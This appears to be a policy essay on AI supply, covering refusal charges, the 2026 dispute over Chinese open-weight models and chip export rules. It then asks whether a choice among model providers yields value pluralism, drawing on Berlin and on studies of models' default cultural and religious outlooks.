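Anthropic has also started charging for some refusals. It normally charges nothing when a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, but it now charges if the request was stopped for involving biology, work on competing models, or attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Cybersecurity refusals remain free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these three categories because, as of September 2026, it measured few mistaken refusals in them.

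The charge is too small to deter one determined person. A sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation used 412 tokens of input. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, it would cost:

412 × $10 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.004

Trying a thousand wordings of that length would cost one person about $4, while sending ten million such requests would cost an organisation about $41,000. The charge therefore deters an organisation harvesting Claude's answers more than it deters a lone attacker.

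It could also fall on honest customers. If the protein-design firm put 200,000 tokens of research papers into one request and the biology filter blocked it, the firm would pay $2 and get no answer. That is about six times what the whole job would have cost at the standard price for Muse Spark 1.2. If the firm then fell back to another Claude model, it would pay for both attempts. Mistaken refusals could be rare across all of Anthropic's customers and still affect much of one biology company's traffic.

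### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model performed nearly as well as leading American models and set off an industry campaign to defend open weights. Some US officials were reportedly considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese models.

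According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List in 2025, which would have required American companies to get a licence to access the labs' models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese developers that distilled American models, a practice he called theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3.

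Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubted the part of the accusation about Fable 5, because the model had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Masnick also rejected the word "theft", arguing that distillation means learning from another model's outputs and that American developers had also trained on whatever text they could get.

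Nearly 200 companies, including the privacy company Proton and the investor Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump and other officials to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked for targeted safeguards instead and warned that a broad ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban would have stopped small operators that already relied on a Chinese model from using it to get around another provider's limits.

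On 24 July, larger companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. PPC Land counted 77 organisations among the first signatories. They argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one provider. They acknowledged that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix more problems when they examine a model directly. They also asked policymakers not to treat ordinary distillation as misappropriation.

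Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommended. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI rent the models out. OpenAI and Google, which make most of their AI revenue from closed models, signed a few days late. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as both favouring more scrutiny. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

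In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do little for safety, because the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. Attackers could still use the models with the weakest safeguards, and the protein-design firm would lose a supplier.

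Amodei recommended three other measures for the United States: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, could be exempt. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. Publishing weights does not change that risk, because such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret.

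Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories about competition and customer control but not about safety. They expected wide access to help defenders, while Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers, particularly in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon far faster than anyone could produce and distribute a vaccine. Amodei wanted tests to settle the question before release, but they would work only if every country with capable developers took part, including China. Amodei thought limited cooperation might be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

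Critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. In a headline, Masnick accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that rules written in the name of safety could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to keep out competitors. The criticism is partly fair, since chip controls and action against distillation would slow Anthropic's rivals. But mandatory tests would also apply to Claude, and a company that cared only about its sales could have supported the ban.

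### The November rule on chips

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule restricting the computing power available to Chinese developers. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips remotely, in data centres outside China, and the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits on chip exports this way.

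Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes when suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. They need one if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay below the limit by splitting its work between sites.

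The rule also formally removed an export-control category for AI model weights that the government had created in January 2025 and said a few months later it would not enforce. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists would stop an American company from downloading or running a Chinese model. The November rule restricts Chinese developers' supply of computing power, which is close to the first of Amodei's three measures. The July proposals would have restricted those developers' customers instead.

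Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With yearly releases, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average, up from three, so operators that rely on Kimi would use older models.

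Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it was already behind schedule. One source attributed part of the delay to American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation, and expected the chip rule to push the release into early 2027 or later. On 23 November, Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If so, better design could make up for some of the lost computing power.

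Slower Chinese releases would affect both honest operators and attackers. If open models fell further behind, a refusal by the leading closed model would delay an attacker longer. The protein-design firm would also have a weaker alternative when Claude declined its requests, and Anthropic would have less reason to worry about losing the firm. Models that people have already downloaded would keep working.

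In early December 2026, the rule was in force but its practical effect was still uncertain. Data centres already providing significant computing power to the companies it covers had until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS was accepting public comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster expected industry's main issues to include the threshold and how linked sites are added together.

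## Whether a choice of suppliers amounts to value pluralism

Government rules affect which models an operator will be able to choose next year. But even if operators have a wide choice, many people may be left with AI that doesn't fit their values. That depends on what value pluralism requires and on who chooses the models.

### What value pluralism requires

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin is the best-known defender of value pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* contrasts this view with monism, the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that people can in principle find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin thought that there are many genuine values and that they often conflict, even when people understand them correctly. For example, a judge who shows mercy may have to give up some justice. Berlin also called values incommensurable,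 apparently meaning that no common unit measures mercy against justice and no general rule ranks one above the other.

Berlin was not a relativist, however. He thought human beings share a basic sense of good and evil, and that "the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering". A pluralist can therefore accept that every provider declines to help with a biological weapon. Such a limit would conflict with pluralism only if it also shut out a reasonable way of life. Berlin's political conclusion was that where a question has no single right answer, nobody should impose one by force, and people's own choices matter a great deal.

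A market in AI is pluralist if, for every group with its own reasonable values, there is at least one product that its members can get at a price they can afford and that serves them well enough by their own standards.

Three other conditions are easy to confuse with pluralism.

| Condition | Meaning | How it can hold without pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Models differ from one another | All of them fail the same group |
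| Permissiveness | Models decline few requests | All the answers share one outlook |
| Operator freedom | Businesses can pick any model | Businesses ignore what their users value |

A market could also be pluralist with little variety. If there were only two groups, two strict models would be enough, as long as each group had one that suited it.

The definition depends heavily on the word "reasonable". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Judging by how many people agree could leave out a small religious community. Berlin would ask whether outsiders can understand a way of life as a human one. That test is more favorable to minorities but vaguer, and a provider would find it hard to turn into a rule.

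### Three kinds of pluralistic model

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a single model can be pluralistic. The table applies them to a woman's question about whether to move her elderly father into a care home.

| Form | What the model does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Sets out all the reasonable answers, such as a duty to care for him at home and her right to a life of her own | Someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and weak views may look as strong as good ones |
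| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a perspective it has been given, such as Confucian ethics | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may stereotype them |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Someone must choose the population, and common but harmful opinions come up often |

A market can produce similar results with models that aren't pluralistic themselves. Someone who consults several one-sided models sees a range of answers, like a reader who buys several newspapers. An operator that picks the model closest to its own outlook gets something like steering.

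A market that matches the population's distribution may still serve people badly. Suppose 50% of people hold one view, 30% a second and 20% a third, and three models each express one of these views and have matching market shares. If people ended up with a model at random, the share who got one that agreed with them would be:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

The market as a whole would match the population, but 62% of people would have a model whose answer they disagreed with. Steering comes closer to meeting the definition because it fits the answer to the person asking.

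Steering also raises the question of whose judgement counts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three groups against which researchers can measure success: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. A business that buys a model also has values, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tests whether a model adopts an organisation's own policy for weighing evidence. In one area, models that differed greatly on this test were about equally accurate. A lender that checked only the decisions might therefore choose a model that approves the right loans but weighs the evidence in a way the lender would reject.

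### The case for switching

The argument that switching protects people from any one developer's values has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Operators can move to another model at a tolerable cost.
2. The models available to them differ.
3. Operators choose the models that suit what their users value.
4. Therefore no one developer's values bind anybody.

Moving is easiest for the operators with the most resources, which weakens the premise about cost. A software company can test its prompts on three models and maintain a router, while a parish council or small charity may have nobody who knows how. The operators who can move don't necessarily protect those who can't. A defender of the premise could point to shoppers who compare prices, who keep prices down for those who don't because a shop can't easily tell them apart. But everybody wants lower prices, and customers want different things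 from a model's values. If the customers most able to leave are software companies that want fewer refusals, a provider that tries to keep them doesn't help a parish council that wants more caution.

The models clearly vary in what they decline, but a sceptic can object that their answers share much the same outlook. The reply is that developers could change this. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* argues that training data probably varies little among the eight models it tested, so companies' design choices must do much to shape the answers on political issues. If so, a company that saw demand for a different outlook could train a model to have it, though this doesn't show that customers can already buy such a model.

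The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that operators' choices reflect what their users value. Most operators that publicly explained a move in 2026 were trying to save money, and what sells isn't always what people value. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which training models to compete for sales, votes or attention could make them misaligned. This typically harms the public, for example when a sales pitch misdescribes a product. Defenders can answer that operators lose business if they ignore their users. That is a good answer for consumer apps with many rivals, but a poor one for employees whose company chose the assistant or patients whose hospital did, because they can't easily leave.

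Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not amount to pluralism. Suppose three developers' models all give secular advice by default. A believer can avoid any one of those developers, so no single developer's values bind her. But she gets secular advice whichever model she uses.

### A mathematical defence of competition

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) offer a more careful argument for the market in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They prove that a person can be well served even if every provider's interests differ from that person's. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, comes close to the person's own.

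In the example, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get well but also wants to sell its own drug. The numbers below are invented. Each company adds 0.2 to the value of its own product.

| Treatment | Benefit to the patient | Value to company 1 | Value to company 2 | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
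| Drug 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Surgery | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Company 1 prefers the worse drug, but the companies' biases between the two drugs cancel out, so the average ranks them as the doctor would.

If the doctor is getting poor advice and a provider could offer better, the better advice would benefit at least one provider as well as the doctor, because the doctor's interests are a mix of the providers' interests. That provider then has a reason to offer it and win the doctor's business. The market can settle only when no such improvement is left.

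The argument fails in the case of surgery, which is best for the patient. Neither company sells it, and no mix of the two companies' interests puts it first. Competition cancels biases that point in different directions, but not a bias that all the providers share. The evidence that models from different developers share an outlook therefore counts directly against this defence.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users who want different things. If providers can treat each user differently and a similar condition holds, every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that knows only what all the providers know.

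The guarantee can fail when each provider must offer everyone the same model, as happens with open weights and anonymous API access. A provider may withhold useful information from everybody because it dislikes what some users would do with it. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which rival providers all do this and the users learn nothing. A new user with unusual aims can also harm users who were previously well served, which can't happen when providers treat each user separately. Under stricter conditions, one remedy is to have the model first ask what kind of user it is talking to.

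They also tested their conditions on American survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. A mix of several models' answers matched a group's opinions better than any single model did, and the match improved as they added models. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative remained the hardest to match. Under the stricter condition, two or three models were enough to give most kinds of group stable coverage, but religious groups needed four or five. Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on particular models, so they could lose more than others if one model disappeared. The models in the data weren't competing for users, so the test shows only that existing models may be varied enough to support such a market.

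In both papers, users compare the models and choose the best one for themselves, but in the cases that matter here, an operator usually chooses. If a hospital's finance department picks the cheapest model, a drug company gains nothing by giving the doctor better advice. The theory is therefore a good argument for letting users choose, but a much weaker one for letting operators choose for them.

### The sceptical case

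Sceptics can set out their argument in the same way.

1. Few models can do the work.
2. Those models are alike where it matters.
3. Operators choose among them on users' behalf.
4. Therefore switching only selects among similar floors.

The number of capable models depends on the task. Two or three may be able to do difficult protein design, while dozens can write a sermon or a protest leaflet. Defenders can add that cheaper models catch up with the leaders within months. That helps a customer whose needs stay the same, but not one who always needs the best model available, such as a security team whose attackers are also improving.

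The best evidence that models are alike comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with a polling company to survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose a favourite from four answers to each. The researchers had written some sets of answers to contrast traditional values with secular ones, and others to contrast an emphasis on economic and physical security with an emphasis on self-expression.

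People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and security-minded answers. Training towards average preferences may be one cause. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this practice smooths over legitimate differences between groups.

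These results describe models' default behavior, which a simple instruction changed a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four separate answers from a model, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. When they asked the model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The models could evidently express the other values but seldom did so unprompted.

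This weakens the sceptical premise, but it does little to support the case for switching. Zhang and colleagues also used the answers as training data to test whether a model could learn to express particular values. Varied answers from one model worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models. A customer who wants a different outlook may therefore gain more from instructing one model well than from having access to 20 others.

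On the last premise, defenders can point out that choosing for other people isn't always a problem. An editor chooses what goes into a newspaper, and readers who dislike it can buy another. Sceptics can reply that newspaper readers see what they are getting, while few people know which model is behind their bank's help page, let alone what it tends to decline.

The sceptical conclusion goes too far. Models differ widely in what they refuse, with refusal rates on the same biology prompts running from almost nothing to over 90%. When they do answer, they write similar things. It is more defensible to say that switching lets an operator choose among very different refusal thresholds but rather similar default outlooks. How much that matters depends on what the customer wants.

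### Four customers

The table compares four customers who are dissatisfied with a provider.

| Customer | What it wants | Would a more permissive model do? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory | Help with harmless work that the model declines | Yes, if it is capable enough |
| Dissident | Criticism of a ruler | Partly |
| Religious publisher | Counsel that follows its tradition | No |
| Fiction app | Darker or more explicit stories | Mostly |

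The laboratory is the easiest case for the defenders. Like the protein-design firm, it can send its blocked requests to another provider, and nearly all of them should go through. But this is weak evidence of pluralism, because the laboratory and the strict provider may have the same values. Both want new medicines and no biological weapons. They disagree about how many harmless requests to block in order to stop a dangerous one.

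Berlin might still see a real conflict here between knowledge and safety, with no formula to settle it. Providers that weigh the two differently give the laboratory a choice of trade-offs. The people who would suffer if a permissive provider got it wrong have no say in that choice, and they can't opt out of an epidemic the way a reader can ignore a novel.

A dissident in exile who runs a campaign site is also fairly well served, since two of the ten models in the Oversight Board's test wrote every critical flyer and poem requested. A dissident who relies on someone else's product is worse off. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, says that governments, companies and international organisations increasingly build on these models, so a model's tendency to avoid criticising a ruler can affect people who aren't subject to laws restricting such criticism. He calls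 this possible "censorship-by-proxy", but accepts that carelessness may explain much of it. He wants companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer.

Dissidents who still live under the ruler have the fewest options. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and Chinese models decline most requests of this kind. Running one of those models at home would not remove its trained refusals.

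More permissive models may not give dissidents the support they want either. Some of the models that gave opinions most readily advised against protesting, often because of the risk to the user. Safety is a genuine value that can conflict with liberty, and a warning about the danger doesn't necessarily favor the government, though a dissident may find it timid. A pluralist market would let the dissident choose between a cautious adviser and a bolder one.

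The fiction app's operator can get the looser limits it wants. Open-weight models already handle a large share of roleplay on OpenRouter. Here, choosing a more permissive model is largely also a choice about values, because many adults value the freedom to read and write about cruelty, crime or sex. The market can count as pluralist even if no provider allows sexual stories about children, since such stories fall outside any plausible account of reasonable values.

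However, some of the app's users may enjoy graphic horror while others prefer a gentler story. A single model with few limits suits only the first group unless the app lets users set their own limits. The operator also has an interest in keeping users online as long as possible. If it chooses a model because users find it hard to stop, having fewer limits helps its revenue but may not help users spend their time as they would like.

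### The publisher that wants a stricter model

A religious publisher has the opposite complaint. It may want a model that declines more, and it certainly wants one that answers differently, so a model that never refuses would not help. Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026) reports a warning from the chief executive behind the Bible App that chatbots without guardrails could undo a generation of Bible translators' work.

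The publisher can easily add some of what it needs. An operator can nearly always impose stricter rules than a provider's floor. The publisher could have its software copy every verse from an approved translation instead of letting the model quote from memory, and it could block topics it considers unsuitable. It can do this with any provider, so it has no need to switch.

Rules of this kind can't supply a different outlook. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) gave 27 models 150 everyday ethical questions and found that they brought up religion less often than people expected. The scoring was lenient, since an answer earned full marks just for naming a faith, one of its customs or one of its leaders. Answers that left religion out could still have been polite, helpful and complete by the usual measures, and counting refusals would not have revealed the omission.

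Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) measured whether models' advice fits a believer's own tradition in *FaithfulBench*. They wrote 555 personal dilemmas based on the respected texts of seven religious traditions and a secular one, and put them to five models from different developers. After the first answer, the user pushed back once, for example by flattering the model or insisting. Two judge models, one of which was also among the five tested, scored the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion in that tradition would endorse).

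The researchers gave the model either no information about the user, a single line describing the user as a practising member of the tradition, or a one-page guide to counselling such a person.

| What the model knew | Gap between the best-served and worst-served traditions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user's faith | 0.55 |
| The user's faith, in one line | 0.31 |
| A one-page guide to the tradition | 0.23 |

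When the models had no information about the user, they gave secular, therapeutic advice that treated religious rules as optional. Their average score was below zero for the two traditions with the most binding rules. Adding one line of context about the user raised the score for Sunni Islam by half a point. This helped more than switching among the five developers would have, since every model served some believers poorly and switching would not have solved the problem.

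Chao (2026) reached a similar result in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, using 120 scenarios about Christian doctrine and pastoral care. Structured instructions improved all 14 models, by about four points on average, and improved their recognition that a person needed a pastor, doctor, lawyer or emergency service by nearly 11 points. Asking a model to compare perspectives helped with questions that divide the churches, such as baptism, but could make answers worse on core beliefs or in a crisis. Publishers therefore should not always want a range of reasonable answers. For example, a Catholic advice service can contribute to a pluralist market by reliably giving Catholic answers.

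The publisher still has reasons to compare suppliers. Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026) reports tests by Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. ChatGPT models scored highest on a general measure of faith and Claude on a specifically Christian one, but none did consistently well. For example, most models' answers about money stressed saving and profit, while many churches also teach generosity. The best supplier therefore depends on which measure the publisher trusts. MissionsBox's *Christian-Aligned Large Language Model Builds Trust in Christian AI* describes another option, a model that Gloo is developing with Christian publishers. Gloo has a commercial reason to report shortcomings in general models, though independent researchers have found similar gaps.

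It is less clear that a stricter model would serve the publisher's readers on their own terms. In one of the FaithfulBench dilemmas, a Catholic must help decide whether a dying father should have medical assistance to die. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told the user's faith, first explained the Church's objection and recommended palliative care and a priest. When the user then asked it to put religion aside, it replied that on secular principles the father's own choice would carry great weight, and its score fell from +1 to −1.

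Kadous and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge advice by the tradition's texts rather than the user's version of them. Someone who puts individual choice first could say that the model did what the user asked. Both judgements rest on reasonable values. If a publisher requires the model to hold firm, its product stays faithful to the tradition. Some readers will want that because they know they may be tempted to argue their way out of a duty, while others will feel that the publisher has overruled them.

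Traditions also have internal disagreements. When Kadous and colleagues compared seven Protestant traditions on ordinary pastoral questions, the practical advice was the same on 78% of the questions. On the other 22%, a single "Protestant" model would have to take sides or say that Protestants differ. No expert in the relevant tradition had reviewed five of the eight sets of dilemmas, so the scores for those sets are less certain.

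Some believers object to tailored models altogether. In *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, published by Christian Daily International, Dennis Petri argues that AI tends to confirm its users' existing bias, whether liberal or conservative. He thinks people need tools that help them find out when they are wrong. This is a serious objection to a market in which each group has its own model, because such a market could meet the definition of pluralism and still leave each person hearing fewer views than before. A publisher could reduce the risk by having its model explain other traditions' beliefs fairly while giving advice from its own tradition.

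### Who gets the choice

In all four cases, the customers who benefit from switching are operators or people who can act as operators. Operators with money and engineers can compare models, tune prompts, negotiate exemptions and run their own hardware. Their users get whatever model the operator chooses.

This matters most for minorities among the users. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 700 prefer one outlook and 300 another. If the operator offers everyone a single model, it will probably choose one that suits the 700. If a separate self-hosted model cost $46,700 a year, as in the protein-design firm's budget, serving the other 300 would cost about $156 each. With 30,000 people in the minority, the cost would fall to about $1.56 each, so large minorities are more likely to get a model of their own.

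Instructions are far cheaper than a custom model. If a one-page guide takes 700 tokens and input costs $1.25 per million tokens, adding the guide to a request costs less than a tenth of a cent. A small community that could never pay for its own model could afford that. But the community would depend on the provider to permit the instructions and on the model to follow them under pressure.

Users may not know there is a choice. OpenRouter tells the operator which model answered, but the user finds out only if the operator tells them. A router may also send two questions in the same conversation to models with different limits. Someone who gets a bland reply about a country's ruler, or secular advice about a religious vow, can't tell whether the cause was the model, a filter or the operator's instructions. They can complain to the operator or stop using the product, but they can't choose to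 avoid a particular model without knowing when it is being used.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that many more people should be able to build AI. At VivaTech in Paris in June 2026, days after the US order on Fable 5, he compared access to "a wide diversity of AI assistants" with a varied press, Maddyness reports. He believes this diversity is only possible with a free and open foundation model from which anyone could make an assistant suited to their language, culture, values and politics. His Tapestry project aims to create such a system.

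LeCun's proposal would let a community change a model's outlook, while switching only lets users choose among the outlooks that a few companies offer. The community would still need people with the skill to make the change, and most users would still depend on what somebody else had built. The comparison with the press also assumes that people know which assistant they are using and roughly what its outlook is, as readers usually do with a newspaper.

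An operator could give its users more of the choice by naming the model behind each answer and letting them pick another. Plain descriptions, such as "answers from a Catholic perspective" or "warns about legal risks but will still write the leaflet", would help more people than names alone. Hardly anyone would guess from the names that Gemini 3 Flash is more likely than Gemini 3 Pro to write criticism of a restrictive government. The operator would have to test that each description was true, and repeat the test whenever the model or its filter changed.
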